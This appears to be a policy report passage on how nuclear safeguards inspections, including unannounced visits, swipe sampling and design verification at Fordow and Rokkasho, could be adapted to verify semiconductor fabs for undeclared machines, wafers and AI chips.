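From 1980 to 1983, the main countries developing centrifuges negotiated a compromise over access in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The participants were the United States, Japan, Australia, the three countries behind the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany), the IAEA, and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. Under the compromise, inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade halls, measuring the uranium that enters and leaves the plant. They could also make a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls, an arrangement called limited-frequency unannounced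 access.

Inspectors at the plant ask to enter a hall on a day the operator does not know in advance, and the operator has to let them in within two hours. Staff can use that time to cover a display or put away a drawing. The arrangement depends on two hours being too short to remove pipework and the uranium gas inside it, as it should be.

The inspectors then walk a route agreed beforehand. At the Washington meeting Peter Friend, Urenco's head of security and safeguards, recommended defining the routes precisely and moving instrument displays so that visitors could not read sensitive data. (Brazil has gone further and screened its centrifuges from view.) Friend accepted that inspectors must have access to the cylinders in the feed stations, the process pipes and valves, the centrifuges and the points where staff take samples. He also wanted cascade halls to contain little besides the uranium-handling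 equipment, which would shorten the route.

Inspectors compare the hall with its declared arrangement and with what they saw on their last visit. A new pipe between two cascades is suspicious because it could carry the product of one into the other for further enrichment. An extra place to feed in or draw off uranium is also suspicious, because material could bypass the stations where inspectors measure it. A valve next to a flange (a bolted pipe joint) is a convenient place to attach equipment, so Friend advised having as few of these valve-flange pairs as possible. Inspectors can also take radiation measurements and check seals.

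How easily inspectors can see a change depends partly on the building. Some of the specialists in Washington wanted smaller cascade halls, while others argued for larger, more open ones with more space between cascades, so that inspectors could see better. They also discussed labelling the pipes and keeping them out of floors and walls, because an inspector with little experience of enrichment can struggle to follow the layout. In a fab, an inspector in the cleanroom would not see the connections down to the subfab.

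The arrangement provides for roughly four to twelve unannounced visits a year, depending on the plant's capacity. Even with twelve, an operator who reconnected two cascades the day after a visit would probably have some weeks before the next one, but couldn't be sure of it. Urenco did not object to frequent visits. Friend said the company preferred them to intrusive, untested monitoring equipment, partly because Urenco competed with plants that had no international inspections.

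### The undeclared change at Fordow

Inspectors found an undeclared rearrangement during an unannounced visit in January 2023 to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant built inside a mountain. In November 2022 Iran had declared that it would connect two cascades there, each with 166 advanced IR-6 centrifuges, and use them to enrich uranium from 5 percent to 60 percent. Inspectors confirmed that arrangement on 22 November, and three days later the IAEA told Iran that it would visit more often and check more thoroughly.

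One of the two cascades had modified pipes that made it easier to rearrange. The IAEA (2023) noted in its quarterly report at the end of February that, under the declared arrangement, the uranium enriched to 60 percent came out of the other cascade.

Inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow on 16 January 2023. When they returned unannounced on 21 January, they found that Iran had connected the cascades in a way "substantially different" from its declaration. The product now came out of the cascade with the modified pipes. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reports that Iran then told the agency it had made the switch on 16 January, after the inspectors left.

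The undeclared arrangement had therefore run for five days. Iran did not say it had waited for the inspectors to leave, and the timing could be a coincidence. But an operator who wants to hide a change has good reason to start just after a visit, when another seems least likely. Inspectors can remove that advantage by occasionally returning the same day or the next morning. The rules allowed this at Fordow, where the IAEA could carry out an unannounced inspection at two hours' notice.

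Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to report a change in a plant's design before making it. The IAEA wrote on 23 January that Iran had failed to do so. *U.S., allies say IAEA report shows Iran inconsistent in meeting nuclear obligations* (Singh, 2023) reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said his organisation had given the IAEA an explanation the same day. Britain, France and Germany were unconvinced, and pointed out in a joint statement that Iran had revised its declaration only after inspectors discovered the change (UK government, *Non-Proliferation Treaty Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2023).

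IAEA reports give different dates for that revision. The 1 February report says Iran supplied an updated declaration on 25 January, during a design check at the plant. Later reports give 25 February, which may refer to a further update.

This is good evidence that unannounced visits can expose a rearrangement quickly, even without the Additional Protocol, which Iran had stopped applying two years earlier. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Fordow had only eight cascades operating, and the inspectors knew that one of the two they were most concerned about was easy to reconfigure. They also visited far more often than the Hexapartite arrangement provides for. Iran had not brought in any undeclared centrifuges, so the case is weaker evidence that such visits can find a hidden machine.

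### What swipe samples add

Inspectors at Fordow took environmental samples on 22 January, the day after they found the change. To take a sample, inspectors wipe surfaces with small cotton cloths from clean kits, seal them in bags and send them to specialised laboratories. Even a minute leak of uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and forms particles that settle nearby. A laboratory can measure the proportion of uranium-235 in a single particle about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

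The cloths from Fordow's product sampling point carried particles with up to 83.7 percent uranium-235, far above the declared 60 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023) argues that the discovery of the changed cascades probably prompted the sampling. The IAEA says only that inspectors took the samples during a monthly check, so they may have planned to take them anyway.

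Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred". It suggested this could have happened when 60 percent production began in November or when a feed cylinder was replaced. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected all the plant's 60 percent product since November. Its contents were enriched to no more than 60 percent.

The cylinder result fits Iran's account, but it could not reveal a brief peak. By mid-February Fordow had produced 19.2 kilograms of the 60 percent material. If 100 grams of that had come out at 83.7 percent, mixing would have raised the average by only about 0.12 percentage points. A particle on a surface, however, keeps the enrichment of the gas that formed it.

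Iran handed over operating data at meetings between 22 February and 19 March. The IAEA compared the data with its own results, and on 30 March it told Iran that it had no further questions at that stage. In its report from the end of May (IAEA 2023), it assessed the information as "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation. It also found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60 percent. The wording is cautious because swipes can show that highly enriched uranium was present, but not how much there was or whether anyone meant to make it.

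The IAEA also installed its first enrichment monitor at Fordow. The agency's head told its board in June 2023 that the device would help inspectors notice variations in enrichment sooner (IAEA, 2023). Until then, inspectors had depended on visits and samples to learn what the cascades were producing.

Swipes can also reveal work that ended long ago. Inspectors sampled a site at Varamin in August 2020, sixteen years after most of its buildings were demolished, and found particles from uranium processing. The IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared pilot plant there between 1999 and 2003.

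Fabs have no known equivalent to nuclear swipe sampling. An undeclared etcher or scanner would leave the same chemical residues as the declared machines around it, so an inspector could not tell from a swipe which machine had left them.

### Which finds began with a tip

Inspectors made the discoveries at Fordow in 2023 during their own visits. In other cases, somebody else's information told them where to look.

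| Case | What led inspectors there | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi calutrons, 1991 | A defector's account and overhead photographs from governments | Calutron parts on trucks leaving a military base |
| Turquzabad, Iran, 2019 | Information that included open sources from September 2018 | Several kinds of processed uranium particles |
| Varamin, Iran, 2020 | Information about work between 1999 and 2003 | Particles consistent with converting uranium from one chemical form to another |
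| "Marivan", Iran, 2020 | Information about explosive tests planned for 2003 | Processed uranium particles in one area |
| Fordow cascades, 2023 | An unannounced inspection | An undeclared change in the connections |
| Fordow particles, 2023 | A monthly check | Uranium enriched to as much as 83.7 percent |

The IAEA does not name the source of its information about Varamin and "Marivan". Iran says that the allegations about these places and Turquzabad came from Israel and were fabricated. The swipes gave the IAEA physical evidence that did not depend on trusting the informant, but they did not settle every question. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles at "Marivan", and the IAEA stopped treating the matter as outstanding. In a later report, the IAEA (2023) said it had not changed its view that Iran carried out undeclared nuclear-related work there.

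A tip can also arrive too late for inspectors to find the equipment. Some of the information about Turquzabad, a storage site, dates from late September 2018. From early November, commercial satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. When inspectors got in the following February, the containers had gone, some of them taken away intact to a place the IAEA could not identify. Particles found at the site showed that the containers had held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment, but inspectors never saw either.

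The IAEA made all three of these Iranian visits under complementary access, during the five years when Iran was applying the Additional Protocol for the second time. Without complementary access, the IAEA would have had the information but no ordinary way to check it.

Western intelligence services had discovered Fordow itself. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders made it public. Intelligence thus played the larger part in finding secret sites, while inspectors were good at noticing changes inside a plant they already visited. Inspectors looking for a hidden scanner in a declared fab would already have the right to enter the plant, but they might need an employee or a supplier to tell them where to look.

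### What inspectors can see in Iran now

The IAEA could not repeat its Fordow inspections today. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November 2026 that Iran had not let the agency into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed, including Fordow, since the attacks of June 2025. Further strikes followed in a war that began in February 2026.

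Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA therefore says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Before the June 2025 attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but it does not know what has happened to that stock. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

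Iran blames the interruption of inspections on the countries that attacked it. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report from the Iranian state media outlet PressTV, cites Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, as saying that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said inspectors would not reach the damaged plants until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

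The IAEA had begun to lose track of Iran's equipment well before the war. In February 2021 Iran stopped declaring how many centrifuge rotors and other key parts it made and held. By early 2023 the IAEA had no information on Iran's stock of those parts. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed at Fordow, but they could not tell how many more Iran might have built and put elsewhere. A fab inspectorate would face the same uncertainty if it could visit the plants but could no longer monitor the companies that make the machines.

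## Searching a fab for undeclared machines and chips

Inspectors can identify a machine as undeclared only if they have a list of the declared ones, so the search starts from a list that the state files long before the visit. Because Baker detailed his procedure only for data centres, an inspectorate would have to adapt his steps to a fab and fill the gaps with procedures from missile treaties.

### The machine register

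A register could hold the machine details that Baker wants states to declare. Each line would give one machine's maker, model, serial number, upgrade level, place on the floor plan and status, such as in production, spare or under repair.

A machine's listed position is as useful as its serial number, because an inspector who finds four etchers in a bay where the register lists three knows where to ask questions. If the register gave only a total for the plant, inspectors would have to count every etcher in the building to notice the extra one.

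The treaty would also have to define what counts as one machine. Many etching and deposition tools consist of several sealed chambers around one robot arm, and each chamber can process a wafer by itself. An operator who added a fourth chamber to a three-chamber etcher could raise its output by up to a third without changing the number of machines. A good register would therefore list chambers too.

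The state should file the register before it knows of any visit and update it whenever a machine moves. Under the inspection protocol of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (INF Treaty), escorts told the leader of an arriving team how many missiles, launchers and other treaty items were on the site and handed over a diagram of where they stood. Fab inspectors would do better with both a register and a diagram on arrival, because a machine that is on the diagram but not in the register may be one that the state had hoped to leave out.

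### Notice and exits

Baker recommends inspecting at short notice and at random times to prevent cover-ups. The INF Treaty shows how this can work between countries that distrust each other. In the first round of inspections, a team flew into the country and named the site between four and 48 hours after its expected arrival, according to the protocol text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The host then had one hour to stop items covered by the treaty from leaving the site, and nine hours to bring the inspectors there.

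A similar freeze at a fab would have to cover machines, machine parts, wafers and finished chips. Nine hours is plenty of time to swap a nameplate, edit a log or send a few pods of wafers to another building. The two hours' notice used at centrifuge plants would suit a fab better.

Once on the site, INF inspectors could patrol the perimeter and stand at the exits. No vehicle big enough to carry a treaty item could leave until the inspectors had examined it. Before searching a building, they could post people at any door large enough for a missile or launcher.

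Inspectors searching a fab for large machines would need to watch only the loading docks, equipment hatches and other big openings. They would have to watch every door and the overhead track if they were searching for wafers. Where the track runs into a neighbouring fab, as it does between two of SMIC's buildings, the operator could use it to send undeclared wafers out of the search area. The agreement could let inspectors stop traffic at that crossing during the search, or at least read the label on every pod that crosses.

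### Matching each machine to the register

An INF team for this kind of inspection had up to ten members, who could split into groups of two or more. A fab team could divide the same way, with most pairs walking the cleanroom bay by bay and one pair working in the subfab underneath. The cleanroom pairs would read the serial number, confirm the model and count the chambers at each position. The subfab pair would look for vacuum pumps and power supplies that serve no registered machine.

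A nameplate is weak evidence because anyone with a workshop can make one. Suppose a fab scraps an old etcher, keeps it in the register, and screws its nameplate onto an undeclared machine of the same type. The machine count and serial numbers would still match the register. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the numbers on major internal parts with the manufacturer's records.

They could also attach tags of their own. START, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, offers a precedent. The US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* allows inspectors to read unique identifiers on missiles for mobile launchers. If fab inspectors put a tamper-evident tag on every machine during their first full count, any untagged machine they found later would have arrived after that count. The tags would not show whether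 the first register was accurate, so inspectors would need to check it with particular care.

The INF time limits would probably be just long enough for a full count. If a fab has 1,000 machine positions and a pair of inspectors spends five minutes at each, five pairs need about 17 hours. An INF inspection could last 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agreed to an extension. At ten minutes per position, the same count takes about 33 hours, longer than even the extended limit. Nuclear inspectors get more time for comparable work. Baker cites an IAEA description of yearly stocktaking at large plants, which can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks.

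### The size rule for other rooms

A fab also has warehouses, workshops, training rooms and disused bays where the register lists nothing. Baker would have inspectors search the equivalent parts of a data centre. A fab owner would want some limit on such searches, and arms control treaties usually base such limits on size.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could look inside any structure, container or vehicle on the site whose dimensions were "equal to or greater than" those listed for the treaty's missiles, stages, launchers or support equipment. If something was too small to hold a missile, stage or launcher, they could only measure it and look at it from the outside. If a space was big enough but the host could show that the smallest such item could not be brought into it, they could not inspect it. A look from the doorway was enough if it satisfied them that the room held nothing relevant.

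START has nearly the same rule. Inspectors may confirm both the declared items and "the absence of any other item of inspection", and they may pursue any object "large enough to contain or to be an item of inspection". According to an FAS analysis of the treaty, this right to confirm absence also applies during visits to suspect sites and formerly declared facilities. For a room, the escort chooses whether to let inspectors measure it, measure its entrances or look inside. If the measurements show that an item could get in and fit, inspectors may look inside from a spot where they can see the whole room.

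The US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 12 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the sizes. For ordinary inspections in the United States, one threshold is 4.1 metres long and 1.88 metres in diameter, based on the Trident I and Poseidon missiles. One Soviet threshold, based on the SS-25, is 7.4 metres long and 1.80 metres in diameter. The annex requires the two sides to change the figures if necessary when a new missile type enters service or an old one is retired.

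The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, gave the host more grounds to refuse access. Escorts could keep inspectors out of a structure if its only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide. They could also refuse to open a container if any of its dimensions was under two metres. These rules were reasonable for tanks, which are more than two metres wide and need an entrance they can drive through.

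A size rule based on an assembled EUV scanner would exempt offices, corridors and small storerooms, but leave any hall or tall bay open to inspection. The exemptions for narrow entrances would not carry over from missile inspections, because a missile stage has to go through a doorway in one piece, while engineers bring a scanner in as crated modules and assemble it inside. They could also wall up the opening afterwards. Fab inspectors should therefore decide which rooms to inspect by the size of the room, regardless of the width of its door.

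Smaller machines weaken the rule further. An etcher might be no bigger than a few wardrobes and could go through a CFE personnel door in sections, so a threshold low enough to catch it would open most rooms larger than an office. The pods that carry wafers are about 40 centimetres across, and a rule based on their size would let inspectors open every cupboard on the site, leaving the owner no protection. A workable agreement might set separate thresholds for scanners and other machines, and rely on sampling to find wafers.

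Both missile treaties also have rules for covered objects. Under START, the escort must satisfy the inspectors that a covered object is what the host says it is, or that it is not a treaty item, but can do so by partly lifting the cover or by letting them measure the object. Under a similar rule, fab operators could keep a confidential machine partly covered while showing its outline and serial number.

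### Recording what does not match

Fabs install, move and retire machines constantly, so even an honest one will have errors in its register. Inspectors would meet three main kinds:

- A machine is on the floor but not in the register, which could be a violation or a late update.
- A machine is in the register but not on the floor. This may be just as serious, because it could be running in a concealed room or at a secret plant.
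- A registered machine is in the wrong place. Usually somebody has moved it and forgotten the paperwork.

The INF procedure is a sensible way to handle all three. Inspectors raised a question with the escorts immediately, and the escorts had to try to resolve it. If they couldn't, the host photographed the object with the inspectors' instant camera and each side kept a print. The team recorded the question, the explanation and the photographs in a report, which it completed before leaving the site and within four hours of finishing the inspection. The host could add written comments.

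Four hours might not be long enough to get an answer from an equipment maker on another continent. A fab agreement could allow a few weeks for an answer and have inspectors put a seal on the machine so that no one could remove or alter it in the meantime.

### Machines registered as something else

A state could also list an illicit machine in the register under a false description. The team would then find a machine where it expected one, and would have to notice that its model or use differed from the description.

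A fab might list a fast new scanner as an older model. Inspectors could check for this by comparing the maker's record for that serial number with the machine's log. For example, a scanner registered as ASML's NXE:3600D, specified at 160 wafers an hour, should not average 200. A fab might also list an immersion DUV scanner, which keeps water between the lens and the wafer to print finer features, as a "dry" scanner. The water piping would reveal that it is an immersion model.

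An owner may say an undeclared machine is a spare, and owners do keep old machines for parts. The easiest thing to check is whether the machine is ready to run. Intel's EUV scanner in Ireland needed about 700 connections, so an owner would struggle to explain why a spare had all of its connections attached. Inspectors could seal the main power connection and read the usage counter, then check both again on their next visit.

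A fab's claim that a machine is under repair will often be true. ASML reported 75 percent availability for its EUV scanners in 2019, which means two or three out of ten would be out of service at a typical moment. Service orders and deliveries of replacement parts should show what went wrong and when. If a machine is said to be under repair at every visit but no parts are on order, it probably works.

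Research and production use the same models of machine, so a scanner labelled "for research" can print saleable wafers. Inspectors could ask where its wafers went, but it would be simpler for the agreement to count research machines towards the plant's capacity, so that the fab would gain nothing from the label.

**Modules awaiting assembly.** The first High-NA scanner reached Intel in more than 250 crates. An inspector who opened a few of them might see only pipes and frames. A fab agreement could name a few essential modules, such as a scanner's main optics, and treat each one as a machine, just as the INF Treaty covered single missile stages as well as whole missiles. The maker's packing lists would show which crates belong together.

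The maker's records matter in nearly all these cases, and ASML's should be good. Maas and colleagues presented exposure counts which show that ASML knows a lot about how heavily its scanners are used. Records for China's new DUV scanners would come from a state-owned Chinese company, which might back up a false register. A machine rebuilt from second-hand parts may have no maker's record.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because an equipment maker may not want to give its customer files to a foreign inspectorate. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), which covers tampering in chip design and manufacture, finds that no single technique protects against it well enough. It recommends neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect privacy. Such a neutral body could also hold the equipment makers' records and tell inspectors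 only whether a serial number exists, which model it belongs to and where the maker last serviced the machine.

Inspectors could also question the staff. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews likely to be effective, including for claims about chip production. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person conversations, since a determined state could stop employees from contacting an inspectorate on their own initiative. Questions with numerical answers would be the most useful in a fab. If a technician says he looks after nine etchers in a bay where the register lists eight, he has exposed a discrepancy, perhaps without knowing it. Managers can rehearse a story much more easily than several hundred shift workers. But the workers may be afraid, and an inspector could not easily protect them after leaving the country.

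Inspectors have to depend on documents and people because swipe samples, which were very useful at Fordow, would not help here. An etcher missing from the register has the same effect on a wafer as a listed one, and the cleanroom's filters and cleaning routines remove stray particles anyway.

### How many items inspectors have to check

Baker wants inspectors to rely heavily on random samples where these give a high probability of detection. In an appendix on costs he gives a formula for the size of the sample, adapted from one by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. For a single inspection it is:

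*n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)*

*N* is the total number of items, *M* is the number that are undeclared, and *p* is the inspectors' target probability of finding at least one undeclared item. One random check misses with probability 1 − *M/N*. The probability that *n* checks all miss is that value raised to the power *n*, and setting it equal to 1 − *p* gives the formula.

Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 chips are undeclared. Each check has a one percent chance of finding one, so inspectors need log(0.1) ÷ log(0.99), or about 230 checks, for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. Only the proportion matters, so 230 checks would also be enough for 100,000 undeclared chips among 10 million.

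Baker multiplies the result by the number of times a year inspectors must repeat the checks. With monthly inspections, 230 checks become 2,760 a year. For the whole world, he assumes 2.5 billion usable chips and a violation that requires 10,000 to 100,000 of them, which gives 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year.

The method works much less well for machines. If a fab has one undeclared machine among 1,000 positions, the formula gives about 2,300 checks for a 90 percent chance of finding it. That is more than the number of positions, because the formula assumes that inspectors may draw the same position twice. If they cross off each position as they go, they need 900 checks, and they may as well do the last 100 to be certain of having seen every position.

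| Undeclared items | Total | Checks for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips | 230 |
| 10 machines | 1,000 positions | 205 |
| 1 machine | 1,000 positions | 900 |

*The machine rows assume that inspectors never check a position twice.*

Sampling could therefore catch a large expansion of the line, but inspectors need a full count to find one extra scanner or etcher. Counting only the scanners would be quick, since a fab has far fewer scanners than etchers and deposition tools, but it would miss an undeclared etcher that relieves a bottleneck.

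To find undeclared items, inspectors have to choose places on the floor or in the store and check whatever they find there against the declaration. They have to choose the places themselves, because an operator with something to hide will pick boxes that contain only declared items. In Baker's inspections for diverted chips, inspectors instead pick serial numbers from the declaration and ask to see those chips. This is a good way to find out whether declared items are missing, but it can't find undeclared ones, because they aren't listed in the declaration.

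### Undeclared wafers in the production line

An undeclared machine in a declared line produces a steady flow of extra wafers, which may be easier to find than the machine. Suppose a fab declares 40,000 wafers a month and an undeclared scanner supports another 3,000. Each wafer spends about three months in the fab, so the building would hold 120,000 declared wafers and 9,000 undeclared ones. By Baker's formula, inspectors would need to check only 32 wafers for a 90 percent chance of finding an undeclared one.

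The inspectors would have to take the 32 wafers from different pods. A pod usually holds up to 25 wafers from one batch, so if one is undeclared, the others probably are too, and reading all of them adds little. The inspectors could pick pods from the overhead stores and the queues beside machines, read the number marked on one wafer in each, and look it up in the list of declared wafers. The list would be useful only if the fab handed it over at the start of the inspection, before knowing which pods the inspectors would open.

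The calculation assumes that the undeclared wafers are missing from the list. A careful operator would list them under a false description, such as test wafers or phone processors. Inspectors might then have to check that the number of blank wafers entering the fab equals the number still in process plus the number shipped, stored or scrapped. In the example, 3,000 extra wafers a month would require either secret purchases of blanks or a false entry in the accounts.

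The fab would be tempted to record that entry as scrap. If it claimed to have thrown away all 3,000 wafers, its scrap rate would rise by about seven percentage points. Baker suggests that inspectors or cameras watch the destruction of old AI chips, and a fab could likewise keep its rejected wafers until an inspector can watch them being destroyed.

Many chipmakers already want detailed records for their own reasons. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, describes a digital record that tracks each device from the raw wafer onward and helps companies investigate anomalies. Digital signatures can reveal later changes to such a record. They do not help if the fab signs false information, so inspectors would still have to compare the records with wafers they collected themselves.

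Wafers from a complete hidden line would never appear among the declared ones, so inspectors would not find them by sampling the declared line, however many pods they opened. They would have to find the hidden line or catch its output leaving the fab.

### Finished chips in storage and at the gate

Finished wafers usually wait in a store before they go to the packaging plant. At 60 dies per wafer and 70 percent yield, a full pod carries about 1,050 working dies. The 10,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example would fill only ten pods, and the million chips around them would fill about 950.

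An inspector who examined 230 dies on six wafers would in effect have made six checks, not 230, because the dies on a wafer are either all declared or all undeclared. If one percent of wafers were undeclared, the chance of finding the undeclared batch would be about six percent. To reach 90 percent, inspectors would need to open roughly 220 pods. If the state instead spread the undeclared wafers across 238 pods, one in each, inspectors who read every wafer in a pod would need to open only about eight.

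Stock can also leave before the inspectors arrive. Baker proposes that data centres and storage sites keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, so that an owner can't always claim that the requested chips have just left. A fab could do the same with finished wafers. A hold of a few days would guarantee that unannounced inspectors found some recent output in storage.

Giving each chip its own identity would help inspectors check chips that have reached the testing stage. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a way to register each chip when it first powers on. The chip sits in a secure device and derives an identity from tiny differences in its own circuits, and a ledger accepts each identity only once. The design protects companies against factories that make extra copies of their chips. An inspector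 could use the same ledger to check a chip taken from a shelf, but a state making secret chips would never register them, so the ledger would help only if inspectors got hold of one.

Catching chips at the gate is harder still. Lifflander (2012) recalls in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* that thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in 1988 to watch a missile plant and inspected every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists weight sensors as well as infrared beams for screening vehicles by size. Similar equipment at a fab's gate could pick out trucks big enough for scanner modules.

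It could not pick out chips. An 800-square-millimetre die about three-quarters of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 1.4 grams, so 10,000 bare dies weigh about 14 kilograms and, without packing, would fit in a small backpack. Inspectors at the exits could search bags and boxes on the day of a visit, but doing so every day would mean searching everyone who works there. Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding the wafers during the three months they spend in the production line.

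## How nuclear inspectors check a plant against its declared design

A search covers only the rooms that inspectors know about, so at nuclear plants the IAEA also carries out design information verification (DIV). Inspectors study the plans, follow the construction, compare the finished plant with its drawings and return at least once a year to look for changes. The IAEA keeps the right to make these checks after the plant shuts down, until it accepts that the plant can no longer be used as a nuclear facility.

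*Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) is the fullest public account of how inspectors check a plant against its declared design. Its description of the procedure is first-hand, because many participants in the workshop, held at Idaho National Laboratory, had been IAEA inspectors or had helped with the agency's design checks. Some of the equipment they discussed has since improved.

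### The questionnaire and the verification plan

DIV starts with a form called the Design Information Questionnaire. The plant's operator fills it in, and the national authorities send it to the IAEA. It covers:

- the plant's purpose, capacity and location
- its layout, and the form, location and flow of the nuclear material inside
- the features that help inspectors measure, contain and watch that material
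- the operator's accounting procedures, including the areas for which it keeps separate accounts

The IAEA officer responsible for the plant checks that the answers are complete and consistent, and compares them with engineering drawings, test data, photographs and magazine articles. This desk work is called design information examination. It can expose a contradiction before inspectors visit the plant, such as tanks on a drawing that are much too large for the declared output. The IAEA sends its questions to the operator through the national authorities.

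The officer then compiles an essential equipment list, which covers the equipment, systems and structures that the plant needs for its declared work, including anything that affects what the plant can do or how much material it can hold. Later inspectors use the list to help decide which changes matter. A new pipe between two process tanks might matter, but a new office partition probably doesn't.

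The officer also writes a verification plan for each phase of the plant's life, from before construction to closure. The IAEA's internal manual, as Durst and colleagues quote it, lists sixteen kinds of activity to choose from. For example, inspectors may examine the building's general design, its utilities or the openings through containment walls, or look for signs of undeclared operation.

On a visit, inspectors first confirm that the plant is where the state said it would be and measure the outside of the building. They then go through the process areas with the drawings, examining any hallway, doorway, pipe trench, basement, mezzanine or upper deck that could extend the process into undeclared space. They count and measure the essential equipment and trace the path nuclear material will take.

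Inspectors have to make some checks before a plant starts up. At a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve used reactor fuel to recover uranium and plutonium, inspectors watch the operator calibrate the instruments that measure the volume and density of liquid in each tank. Later plutonium measurements depend on those calibrations, and the tanks are hard to reach once they have held radioactive liquid.

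After start-up, inspectors normally repeat the design check once a year, usually during the plant's annual stocktaking. They also repeat it when the plant enters a new phase or the operator makes a modification that changes its capacity. The yearly check covers only part of the verification plan, so an inspector relies heavily on what colleagues recorded in earlier years. If those colleagues missed a room during construction, a partial check ten years later is unlikely to find it.

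### Early notice under modified Code 3.1

Inspectors can follow construction only if the state tells them about a plant early enough. The deadline is in Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed document that accompanies each state's safeguards agreement. The original wording let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when builders could already have poured all the floors and closed up the walls.

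In 1992, after inspectors had learned how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA's board called on states to report plant designs much sooner. States were to supply preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build a plant, authorised its construction or decided to modify an existing one, and to add detail as design and construction progressed. The revised rule is known as modified Code 3.1.

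Fordow shows what inspectors lose when a state reports late. Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 but said in 2007 that it would return to the older one. The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the arrangement by itself. When Iran disclosed Fordow in September 2009, it argued that it had met the 180-day deadline because no nuclear material had arrived. Inspectors first entered the plant that October and found construction well advanced. They could compare the finished halls with Iran's drawings, but it was too late to watch the tunnelling and see whether any passages had been closed off.

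A state that wants to hide a plant will break either version of the rule. The modified version still helps because it makes an undeclared plant a violation during construction. Under the older version, a government accused of building one could say it had planned to report the plant later, and the IAEA would have trouble proving otherwise.

### Ten years of checks at Rokkasho

The IAEA's largest design check took place at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan. In the mid-1990s, inspectors began by reviewing drawings in the Tokyo office of the plant's owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited. The drawings were on a computer in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the Japanese authorities had sealed, so neither could open it alone. Even at this stage, inspectors looked for routes by which someone could remove nuclear material and for places to put cameras.

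Construction started in 1996. Many of the process buildings have up to four basement levels, and inspectors checked the depth of the excavations before the builders poured the concrete, when an undeclared basement would be easiest to find. They visited about every three months at first, and monthly once workers began to install pipes and tanks.

For the first six years, the inspectors used tape measures, laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. These worked reasonably well for walls and floors but less well for rooms packed with pipework. From 2002 they used a 3D laser scanner, which recorded a room in far more detail than anyone could sketch. They scanned during the visit, then returned to their on-site office to check the dimensions against the drawings.

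The scanner created new work for inspectors. Builders worked around the clock and often left scaffolding and tarpaulins in the way, so inspectors had to time their scans carefully. A crowded room needed scans from several corners, and merging the scans took a lot of time. If an inspector had not noted where the scanner stood, the results were very hard to interpret. Many inspectors had also never learned to read engineering drawings.

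Rokkasho's owner made the effort easier by appointing a team to coordinate with inspectors and paying for one of its own experts to work at IAEA headquarters. Rokkasho is therefore good evidence that inspectors can keep up with an enormous construction project when the owner helps them. It is much weaker evidence that they could find a basement the owner was hiding, because even monthly visits leave weeks in which builders could dig a side chamber and cover its entrance.

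Plant designers can also make design information verification (DIV) easier. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* encourages them to consider, before they settle the design, how inspectors will work in the plant, partly to avoid expensive rebuilding later. The process is voluntary and adds nothing to what a state must declare.

### What each tool can reveal

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
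|---|---|---|
| Drawings, tape measures and laser distance meters | Rooms, walls or equipment of the wrong size | A space behind a wall or under a floor, unless the measurements fail to add up |
| 3D laser scanner | Visible changes of about a centimetre since an earlier scan | Anything behind a solid surface, and the inside of tanks |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Cavities, pipes and metal objects under a floor or inside a wall | Deeper objects in wet or clay soil, and what a cavity is for |
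| Infrared camera | Warm pipes, and the outlines of slabs and walls | Anything that leaves the surface in front of it at an even temperature |
| Satellite images | Excavations, foundations and earth-moving | Work under a finished roof |

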